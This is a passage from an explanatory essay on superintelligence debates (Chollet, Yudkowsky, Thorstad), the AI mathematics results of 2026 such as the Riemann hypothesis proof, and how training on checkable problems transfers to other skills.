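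Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, accept that general intelligence exists but deny that it is one quantity. They define it as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Combining performance across all of these into one score requires choosing how much each goal and environment counts. A system that scores 3.56 under one weighting might score very differently under another that is equally reasonable. People are limited too, since most human plans would fail at once in the deep sea or in interstellar space.

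The five premises do not depend on measuring ability with a single score. They concern whether a system can solve a list of problems, such as finding drugs, designing reactors and writing better solvers, and a system that could solve them all would be general enough. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect AI to combine superhuman ability at some things with surprising failures at others, in patterns unlike those of people. If they are right, a simple mistake does not show that a system lacks great ability elsewhere, and a brilliant proof is only weak evidence that it could plan a clinical trial well.

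### Chollet on brains and their surroundings

Chollet's essay attacks Good's argument. In an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet summarises that argument: building a problem-solving AI is itself a problem, so the AI could solve it, perhaps better than people can. His objections do not depend on the no free lunch theorem.

Chollet argues that intelligence belongs to a whole situation, including a body, an upbringing and a culture. A human brain placed in an octopus might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company never acquire language. He compares improving the brain without changing its surroundings to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

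Yudkowsky accepts that every mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but denies that it must need a lot. An AI might take three days to learn to control an octopus's body, which would be only a short delay. He also observes that people have walked on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived, because the Moon follows the same physical laws as the Earth. An octopus could not have got there. If dependence on surroundings did not stop people from becoming far more capable than octopuses, it need not stop machines from far surpassing people.

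Chollet's other main objection is that no single brain has ever designed a more intelligent one. If superhuman AI arrives, he argues, civilisation will have built it, using books, computers and the work of countless people over a very long time. The AI will be one more contributor to civilisation, no more able than any person to produce a better AI by itself.

Yudkowsky answers with the example of Go. People built their knowledge of the game over many centuries, and no individual could have worked it all out alone. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero went far beyond that knowledge after playing against itself for three days. One system can therefore overtake what a civilisation has learned, at least about Go. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why another system could not do the same in scientific investigation.

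Unlike medicine, Go has exact rules and a perfect test of who won, so AlphaGo Zero could get all the experience it needed inside a computer. A system cannot discover how a drug affects the liver by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero's success is therefore good evidence that a single system can outdo a civilisation at some tasks, but weak evidence that one could do so in medicine.

Chollet's point about civilisation also applies less to software than to people. The owners of a superhuman solver can run thousands of copies together, and every copy can use the same books and computers that people use. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who are sped up a thousandfold and can use computers but can't run new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that progress might be only 50 times faster, because the researchers would often have to wait for their computers. This is a guess, but if Chollet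 is right that brains were never "a significant bottleneck" in designing AI, the speed-up should be close to zero.

### Whether improvement would keep going

Yudkowsky had set out a fuller case four years earlier in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The paper treats the question as one about returns on investment: if an AI puts its effort into making itself more intelligent, how much further improvement does each improvement make possible?

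He introduces the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons each one produces is called $k$. The reaction dies away if $k$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. When Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes, the number had doubled 14 times, growing about 16,000-fold.

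The growth was this slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If $k$ had been 1.0006 without these late neutrons, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on both how long each cycle takes and how much it returns. Yudkowsky says he does not mean the reactor as an argument that AI will behave the same way.

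For AI, he describes what might happen at different values of $k$. If $k$ is below 1, returns shrink so fast that self-improvement stops almost at once, and millions of copies of John von Neumann would achieve little more than one copy would. For example, if the gain from an amount of work $w$ is $\ln w$, a million units of work would bring a gain of 13.8, and reinvesting that gain would add only about 0.00001 to it. If $k$ is slightly above 1, AI joins an economy that already grows by reinvesting, and growth speeds up gradually, perhaps until the economy takes between a month and a year to double. If $k$ is well above 1 and the loop is short, an AI rewrites its own software, obtains more computers and far surpasses people before anyone builds a new chip factory.

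Yudkowsky defends the last of these. As he reads the fossil record, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become exponentially harder to produce. He also points out that people have never been able to use what they learned to improve their own brains. Farming and science made them richer and better informed, but their neurons stayed the same size and speed. An AI could use its gains to give itself a larger and faster "brain" and better algorithms.

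The second point is stronger. It gives a good reason to expect higher returns from AI than from human history, but not to expect returns above 1. Yudkowsky himself calls the short form of the fossil argument "incredibly oversimplified". Even a correct account of how natural selection improved brains might be of little use in predicting how hard it will be for engineers to improve a neural network.

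In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that nobody has shown returns would stay high for long enough. He is willing to grant that general intelligence makes sense and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He considers this claim so unusual that it needs very strong evidence.

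Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that high returns would last. He also argues that the comparison confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

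Thorstad makes a related complaint about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) divides the effort going into AI by the difficulty of improving it:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{design effort}}{\text{difficulty}}$$

If effort rises in line with the AI's intelligence and difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets growth to infinity by assuming that difficulty falls as intelligence rises. He supports this assumption with the steady doubling of computing power, which he says took roughly constant effort. But Thorstad cites economists who found that keeping up the doubling of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

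His other reasons for doubt are that good ideas become harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that growth eventually meets physical limits. These are good reasons to expect an intelligence explosion to end, but they leave open how far it would go first. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as it was, the process still runs ten times faster. Chalmers agrees that there are physical limits but replies that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near them.

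Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, computing power rose exponentially while Elo ratings rose linearly. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so this evidence doesn't show whether ability grew slowly. Anyone who predicts exponential growth in intelligence therefore has to say what units they are using.

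If Thorstad is right, it is doubtful that a solver would keep designing much better solvers, and so doubtful that advances would continue without limit. But a solver that levelled off well above the best people could still tackle a large share of today's problems. His paper is therefore a much stronger objection to an intelligence explosion than to the hope that AI will find many new drugs.

### Where evidence has to decide

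No theorem rules out a solver general enough for the argument, but defining such a solver does not guarantee that anyone will build it. To show that a superhuman solver exists, researchers need to identify problems that a machine solved after the best people had failed, and say what kind of problems they were. They can measure how far a model's ability generalises by training it on one kind of problem and testing it on another.

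The useful evidence on self-improvement is how much research each further gain in AI requires, and whether AI can supply that research faster than the requirement grows. Unsolved problems will matter more in some fields than in others. For a particular drug, for instance, historians can count the years spent finding the molecule and the years spent testing it. It is harder to test beforehand whether people would use a machine's solutions, because that depends on laws, prices, and whether the machine is as docile as Good required.

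## What AI had solved by the end of 2026, and how

Mathematics is the easiest place to look for a superhuman solver because mathematicians keep lists of problems they cannot solve. Each problem has an exact statement, and the best mathematicians have already tried and failed to solve it. If a machine offers a solution, mathematicians can check the proof.

In February 2026, AI companies were still testing models on problems that people had already solved. First Proof was a set of ten research problems written by leading experts who had the answers. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten, but reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that its attempts were hard to verify without expert review.

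In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points at unit spacing gives $n - 1$ pairs, and a suitably scaled square grid gives somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than the grid, and specifically that for any fixed $c$ above 0, every arrangement has fewer than $n^{1+c}$ pairs once $n$ is large enough. The model found arrangements with at least $n^{1+c}$ pairs for some fixed $c$ above 0 and infinitely many $n$. The proof took 18 pages of ordinary prose. According to the research group Epoch AI, a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument uses a deep theorem that nobody had written out in Lean.

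In July, Anthropic's model Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that use only addition and multiplication to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. Near each point, such a map stretches or squeezes space by some factor. The conjecture was that if this factor is the same nonzero number everywhere, a second map of the same kind will undo the first. Howlett (2026) reports in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that Claude's counterexample was the length of a tweet. Anyone can check it by showing that the factor is constant and nonzero, and that the map sends two different points to the same place.

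### Ten problems in August

At the start of August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems, which an internal version of a model called Astra had solved. OpenAI said nobody had made progress on the main result for any of them in at least ten years. The best-known solution in group theory was the construction of a non-sofic group.

A group is a collection of symmetries with a rule for combining them. For example, all the ways to shuffle a deck of 52 cards form a group, because one shuffle followed by another is also a shuffle. SiliconANGLE describes a sofic group as one whose structure can be approximated by shuffling a finite deck. More exactly, for any finite part of the group there is a deck, perhaps an enormous one, whose shuffles combine in the same way as the group's elements for nearly all the cards. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and nobody knew whether every group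 was sofic until Astra constructed one that was not, 27 years later.

Another of the ten is about colouring. Join every pair of $n$ points with a line and give each line one of $k$ colours. If there are enough points, some triangle will have all its sides the same colour, however cleverly anyone chooses the colours. The multicolour Ramsey number is the smallest $n$ for which this happens. It is 3 for one colour, 6 for two and 17 for three. Mathematicians knew that it grows at least as fast as some fixed number raised to the power $k$, and Astra proved that it eventually outgrows every such power. Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, had not necessarily expected to see this solved in his lifetime, according to Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*

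A third result concerns the largest possible size of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. In the plane, the largest area is 4.5, that of the triangle with corners at (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Eugène Ehrhart had conjectured that the largest volume in $d$ dimensions is $(d+1)^d/d!$, and Astra proved it for every $d$. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* also includes better limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions, and a proof that a problem important to new kinds of encryption is hard to solve even approximately.

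OpenAI's staff chose the problems, and the model found the arguments. People then worked with the same model to turn these into manuscripts totalling 249 pages, and the model translated each argument into Lean. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step, but the finished proofs never use it.

OpenAI said the tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) cost roughly $2,000. The wording suggests a total for all ten problems, though the programmer Simon Willison took it to mean $2,000 each. Willison (2026) also noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems the model had failed to solve, so readers cannot tell whether it solved most of the problems it tried or only a small fraction.

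Astra may not have been necessary for all ten problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a report that two models already on sale, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable, had since proved that non-sofic groups exist. Mowshowitz concludes that often the only obstacle is that nobody has asked the right question. This goes a little too far, because the people who asked Sol and Fable already knew that a model could solve the problem, which someone choosing among many open problems would not know.

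### One expensive result and hundreds of cheap ones

An answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each, came in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speeds within a finite time. It can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, but the case without a force is still open.

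OpenAI's solution is 166 pages long and used at least $15 million of computing, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. An OpenAI model checked it in Lean. People contributed much more to this solution than they did in August. Everyone involved agrees that it builds on an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in recent years. Two other mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, were already working on the problem with several companies' models, and they disagree with OpenAI about who deserves credit for what.

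OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts of results from an unreleased model. OpenAI sorted them into 372 groups, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) explains, so some news reports counted 722 results and others 372. This time OpenAI also disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviews the release and reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems the model tried. Machine-checked proofs accompany 42% of the results. OpenAI warned that the others may contain errors, as *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs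 and repaired fourteen, a number of repairs that Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider normal for new mathematics.

Most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive subscription, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so nobody outside the company can tell whether most of the other prompts contained useful hints.

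Leech and his co-authors very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000, not counting failed attempts. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost as much as a successful one, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,000 to $11,000 for each of the 372 results. Even $11,000 is less than a university pays a mathematician for a few months' work.

Some of the 372 problems are very important. One is a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether any algorithm can tell which polynomial equations have solutions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. The new 62-page paper gives the same answer for fractions, though it relies on two other papers from the same release. A result about prime numbers took more computing than the others, but a stronger result soon superseded it.

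### Algorithms that nobody will run

Three of the autumn's other results are about how fast computers can solve problems, and all three refuted beliefs that computer scientists had relied on for decades.

The most famous such hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Each puzzle has $n$ statements and a list of conditions, each involving three of the statements, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The aim is to make each statement true or false so that every condition is met. Trying every combination takes $2^n$ attempts, and cleverer methods had cut this to about $1.3^n$. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), that exponential growth is unavoidable because, for some fixed $\delta$ above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps on some puzzles.

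The hypothesis is false. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a refutation on 26 October. Anthropic's paper, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), presents an algorithm that runs in time $2^{o(n)}$, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$, as $\sqrt{n}$ does. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is harder than finding one. An internal Claude model found the central idea on 16 October with no human input, and the proof has a Lean version. The page where Anthropic posted the paper lists the level of human understanding as "some parts". Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).

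Neither algorithm has any practical use. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, Anthropic's is faster than trying every combination only when there are more than $10^{10000}$ statements. The observable universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider worked through the settings in OpenAI's version and found that it tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least $2^{131071}$ statements or conditions, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, also confirms that the Lean proof states the intended result, though with a weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis. The refutation does not show that P equals NP, which would require an algorithm that takes polynomial time, such as $n^3$ steps. But researchers had assumed ETH to show that many other problems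 are hard, and those arguments are now unsupported.

Three weeks earlier, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, had refuted two similar assumptions. The 3SUM problem is to find out whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero. The usual method takes about $n^2$ steps, and the new one about $n^{1.9992}$. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every pair of points on a map of $n$ points. The usual method takes about $n^3$ steps, and the new one about $n^{2.9995}$. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened.

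Savings this small also matter only in theory. For 3SUM, the new method divides the work by about $n^{0.0008}$, so $n$ would have to be $2^{1250}$, or about $10^{376}$, to halve the work. Theorists care because they had thought 2 and 3 were probably the best possible exponents, and thirty years of attempts had not lowered either.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859, and it was the most famous open problem in mathematics.

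The hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A formula that Carl Friedrich Gauss studied gives a good estimate of how many primes are below any number $x$. The error in this estimate depends on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the points where the function equals zero. Apart from some that barely affect the error, every zero has a "real part" between 0 and 1, and a zero with real part $\sigma$ adds an error of roughly $x^{\sigma}$. The real parts come in pairs symmetric about $\frac{1}{2}$, so the error would be smallest if every real part were exactly $\frac{1}{2}$, as Riemann hypothesized.

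Before October, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. OpenAI's October release included a 199-page proof that there are none above $\frac{7}{8}$. Six weeks later, Alpöge and Claude brought the limit down to $\frac{1}{2}$. For $x = 10^{16}$ there are about 279 trillion primes. An error of $x^{7/8}$ would be about 100 trillion, so at this size the October result says very little. The Riemann hypothesis implies a much tighter limit, which Lowell Schoenfeld published in 1976:

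$$\text{error} < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

This comes to about 147 million, or one part in 1.9 million. Andrew Sutherland of MIT has since used Lean to derive Schoenfeld's limit from the new proof.

Instead of a paper, Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean in more than 175,000 files, only one of which had comments. In the note, he said that a written version would run to over 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that three days later he said this figure was a joke, and that he had deliberately made the proof long because he finds big numbers funny. The true length was about 60,000 pages, and he expected most of it to be unnecessary. Much less is public about how he and Claude found the proof than about how other people checked it.

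Within a day, volunteers had done the checking. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four things that they confirmed. (Mathlib is the standard library of mathematics in Lean.)

- **The statement is right.** Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had examined long before.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it without errors and got identical files.
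- **It proves that statement and not a similar one.** Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version.
- **Every step is valid.** Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof.

Because a flaw in Lean itself could let a false proof through, the volunteers also used two checkers whose own reliability has been formally proved. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate check on the university's servers. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that one of the independent checkers went through 1,484,729 definitions and theorems and found no errors.

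None of this required following the argument, so volunteers could be sure within a day that the hypothesis was true. Rubinstein, however, still took thirteen of the steps on trust in the 265-page second draft of a guide to the proof.

Shortening the proof was harder than checking it. Volunteers deleted every part that the final theorem did not use, but this removed only about 8% of the code, and what was left would not compile. They also found that the final argument made up 6.6% of the whole. The rest built the tools it needed, many of them well-known theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. Luke Sernau and some colleagues at Anthropic then rewrote the proof with Claude, and by 25 November they had cut it by 99.56%, to 76,000 lines, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. They also wrote a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. The original took 21 hours to compile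 on a powerful server, whereas the 76,000-line version takes an hour or two on an ordinary computer. *黎曼猜想证明通过独立验证* (听雨, 2026) reports that Sutherland and Rubinstein's group each rebuilt the 76,000-line version from its source, and that six checkers accepted it.

### What sort of mathematics models do well

These results count as superhuman problem-solving, but the October model failed on more than nine in ten problems, so the range of this ability is less clear. Gowers took up this question in August, a few days after OpenAI's ten results. He tried to rule out some bad answers, without claiming to have a good one.

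Gowers first rules out the idea that models are better than everyone at every part of mathematics. He argues that models work so much faster than people that, if this were true, they would already have produced a flood of results. That flood came two months later, but it does not show that models are better at everything. It could also have come from a model that is much better at a few things and attempts 4,000 problems.

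Gowers then considers whether models are especially good at finding counterexamples. Most of the famous problems they had solved by August were settled this way, including the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures and the non-sofic group. He points out that models can also prove difficult statements, so this cannot be their only strength. In OpenAI's August list, at least five of the ten results are proofs that a statement holds for every object of some kind, such as every packing of spheres or every convex shape.

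Defining a counterexample is also harder than it seems. Gowers's example is Ivan Vinogradov's theorem that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. This means there is a number $N$ beyond which every odd number is such a sum. The theorem's negation says that for every $N$, some larger odd number is not the sum of three primes. Vinogradov found an $N$ that breaks this general rule, so in a purely logical sense he found a counterexample. But nobody would call it one, because he was not looking for a special $N$. He took an arbitrary large odd number and worked out how to write it as a sum of three primes, and $N$ came out of the calculation at the end. Gowers concludes that the logical form of a statement is not enough, and that we have to ask which object the mathematician is looking for.

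The same question can be asked of the later results:

| Problem | What the model had to produce |
|---|---|
| Unit distances; Jacobian conjecture; sofic groups | A family of arrangements, a map, a group |
| ETH; 3SUM; shortest paths | An algorithm, with a proof that it is always correct and fast enough |
| Ehrhart's conjecture; Riemann hypothesis | An argument that covers every convex shape, or every zero |

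The algorithms are difficult to classify. Each is a counterexample to a claim about all algorithms, but much of the work goes into proving that it handles every possible input. The Riemann hypothesis is easy to classify because no single object could have proved it.

The October release also counts against the counterexample theory. Leech and his co-authors found that only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples, so even if models were especially good at finding them, most of their results were now of other kinds. Another explanation for the early pattern is that mathematicians usually try to prove the conjectures they believe. They had spent decades trying to prove the Jacobian conjecture and probably much less time trying to disprove it, so counterexamples may have been the easiest famous results left. This would also explain why counterexamples made up a smaller share once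 models improved. This explanation is only a guess, because OpenAI selected the handful of August results, while the October ones came from a much longer list.

### Memory and search, or new ideas

One common explanation of how the models solve mathematical problems is that they have read nearly everything mathematicians have published, and they try one known method after another without getting tired. The other is that they have new ideas. Which is right affects how far the ability would extend beyond mathematics, because a model that depends on known methods would need a field where many good ones have been published.

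Several cases support the first account. The Navier–Stokes solution followed an approach people had invented. The October paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, although it also introduces a new sieve (a technique for counting numbers that have no small factors). Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT cites 92 other works. Wide reading also helps because mathematicians lose track of their own results. On Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős's problems, the status of 111 problems changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025. According to Quanta Magazine, some had been solved years earlier, and their status changed only because somebody had found or checked the old proof.

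But tireless search explains less than it seems to, because most of the searches were short. Leech and his co-authors estimate that an average October result took between 1 million and 20 million tokens. The upper figure is about 15 million words, which would take a person thinking at the speed of speech, 150 words a minute, about 1,700 hours, or roughly a working year. The lower figure would take two working weeks. Mathematicians have spent far longer than this on many of the same problems, so the model must have been good at choosing what to try, much as chess grandmasters beat early programs while looking at far fewer moves. The $15 million spent on Navier–Stokes would have paid for at least 15,000 results at the October price, so brute effort may have counted for much more there.

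Experts' surprise is also some evidence of new ideas, though not very strong. The number theorist Frank Calegari called the October result on the zeta function one that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". Such surprise shows that specialists had not seen the approach, but the approach may not have been new, since a method that is routine in one field can easily surprise a specialist in another.

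A better test is whether other people can use the idea again, and the May result on unit distances passes it. OpenAI lists five papers that build on the result, including *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, by Bloom and three colleagues. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi had conjectured that a set of numbers cannot have both few different sums and few different products. The numbers from 1 to 10, for instance, have only 19 different sums when added in pairs, but 42 different products. Mathematicians had believed the conjecture for more than forty years. Because the unit-distance argument helped to overturn a second conjecture, it contains something new, whether or not each of its parts was already known.

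The results seem to combine well-chosen known methods in new ways, with an occasional new tool. Most good human proofs do the same, so the difference between the two accounts may be smaller than it sounds, at least for problems that somebody has already stated. But combining known methods works well in mathematics partly because mathematicians publish their arguments in full. A chemist's paper often leaves out the know-how that makes an experiment work, and a diplomat may never write down why a negotiation succeeded.

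### Questions and theories

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, thinks models are already superhuman at some mathematical tasks. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote after the Navier–Stokes result that he no longer expects anyone will ever need him to prove a theorem. He also thinks the singularity has already begun but is "wildly unevenly distributed", since he still has to do chores such as unloading the dishwasher himself.

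Litt's word "some" is important because people chose the question behind almost every result so far. OpenAI assembled the list of 4,000 problems, and Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. The answer to a good question would explain something or open up new work. No program can check for that, so companies cannot train models to ask good questions the way they train them to write proofs.

One case from August comes close to an exception. Jarred Sumner asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis and guided its investigation. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but along the way it found a different theorem about the zeta function's zeros. According to Anthropic, Claude offered to write this up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. The paper, Claude (2026), lists Claude as its author, while two of Anthropic's mathematicians take responsibility for presenting it.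 Claude used some judgement in recognising that the by-product was worth reporting, but the judgement was easy because almost any new fact about these zeros would interest number theorists.

Models have also done little so far to build theories, as opposed to solving listed problems. Gromov introduced the concept of sofic groups in 1999, and over the following years other mathematicians found that it connected several subjects. Évariste Galois did something similar on a larger scale around 1830, when he used groups of symmetries to explain why some equations have no general formula for their solutions. None of the AI results of 2026 has introduced a concept that others have organised a subject around. It is too early to conclude much from this, because Galois's work went unpublished until 1846 and mathematicians needed decades more to see how much it explained.

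## Does skill at checkable problems carry over to other problems?

Companies train models to prove theorems and write programs by giving them problems whose answers a computer can check. Research plans and peace treaties can't be checked this way, so models have to get good at them by other means. Skills learned from mathematics and code might carry over, or companies might replace the automatic check with something less reliable, such as another model's opinion. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly on small models.

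### How a model learns from a check

The usual training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It starts with a language model that can already solve some of the problems, and repeats four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at a problem, for example eight.
2. A program checks each attempt, perhaps by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests. An attempt that passes earns a reward of 1, and one that fails earns 0.
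3. The training software compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine what the model writes) so that better attempts become more likely and worse ones less likely.

In a common version, the strength of the adjustment for attempt $k$ depends on its reward $r_k$, the group's average reward $\bar r$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's rewards:

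$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If only one passes, it gets +2.65, so a success is weighted more heavily when successes are rarer.

Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem. Training makes every step in a passing attempt more likely, including the useless ones, but over thousands of problems the useful steps appear in passing attempts more often. A model can thus pick up the habit of checking its arithmetic, even though the program rewards only the final answer.

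If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) calculates that this happens 43% of the time when each attempt has a 10% chance of passing, and 66% of the time when the chance is 5%. At a 1% chance, it would be 92% of the time. RLVR therefore works best on problems that the model already solves occasionally.

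A check is also valuable after training. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem at each attempt, and makes 500 independent attempts. The chance that at least one is right is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993$$

If each of a model's 500 answers has a 1% chance of being right, a perfect checker will find a right answer about 99% of the time. Without a checker, a randomly chosen answer is still right only 1% of the time. An unreliable checker is much less useful than a perfect one. If it accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, it will accept about 5 right answers and 25 wrong ones, so a randomly chosen accepted answer is right about 17% of the time.

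### Two hypotheses

Suppose RLVR has made a model better at the checkable problems it was trained on, and someone then gives it a kind of problem that was not in the training.

Under the first hypothesis, the model has learned general habits of reasoning, such as testing a guess or going back after a mistake. These habits help with nearly any problem, so the model will also do better on the new kind, even if nobody can check the answers automatically. Under the second, RLVR has improved the model only on problems with automatic checks, by making it better at producing what those checks accept. On other problems, it will do no better than before, or worse.

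Both hypotheses allow for degrees, so it helps to have a measure. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, use a transferability index for models trained on mathematics:

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on other tests}}{\text{average relative gain on mathematics tests}}$$

A relative gain is the improvement divided by the starting score, so a rise from 20% to 30% is a relative gain of 50%. An index of 100 means other abilities improved as much as mathematics, 0 means no transfer, and a negative number means the training made other abilities worse.

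### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan and colleagues first compared more than 20 published models that were good at mathematics and found that most had not improved in other areas. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than those trained by imitation, in which a model learns to reproduce solutions that a stronger model wrote. But the models also differed in size, design and data, so the researchers trained two versions of one 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems.

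Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on one year's problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 13% to 56%. The model's average rose from 30% to 51% on four tests of other reasoning, including programming and science, and from 46% to 53% on four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation. Training by imitation brought a similar gain in mathematics, but the average on the four tests that need little reasoning fell to 21%.

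The reinforcement-learning version had an index of about 80 for other reasoning and 29 for the remaining tests. These figures are weaker support for general habits than they look, because both depend heavily on tests where the original model scored very low. On a planning test, the score rose from 11% to 65%, a relative gain of more than 500%. The first index would be about 15 without that test, and the second would be about 5 without the test of questions about conversations. Imitation also raised the planning score, to 69%, so much of that gain may have come from learning to answer the questions at all. The comparison between the two methods is more convincing. Imitation cut the score for following instructions from 69% to 42%, while reinforcement learning left it at 70%.

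Another experiment found no benefit outside mathematics. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) tracked a model during reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. After 100 training steps, its accuracy had risen by 1.7 percentage points on mathematics and fallen by 0.3 points on other subjects, and the gap grew as training continued. The fall is so small that it looks more like no transfer than harm.

Training on mathematics may also carry over unusually poorly to other subjects. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on one of six checkable subjects at a time and measured the effect on the other five. Training on questions about data tables raised scores in "simulation" (working out what a program will do) by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised them by only 5.0.

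They explain this with the direction in which training moves the model's parameters. Let $g_A$ be the gradient for subject A, which shows how each parameter affects the model's error (its "loss") on A, and let training take a small step of size $\eta$ to reduce that error. The effect on subject B is then

$$\text{change in error on B} \approx -\eta \, (g_A \cdot g_B)$$

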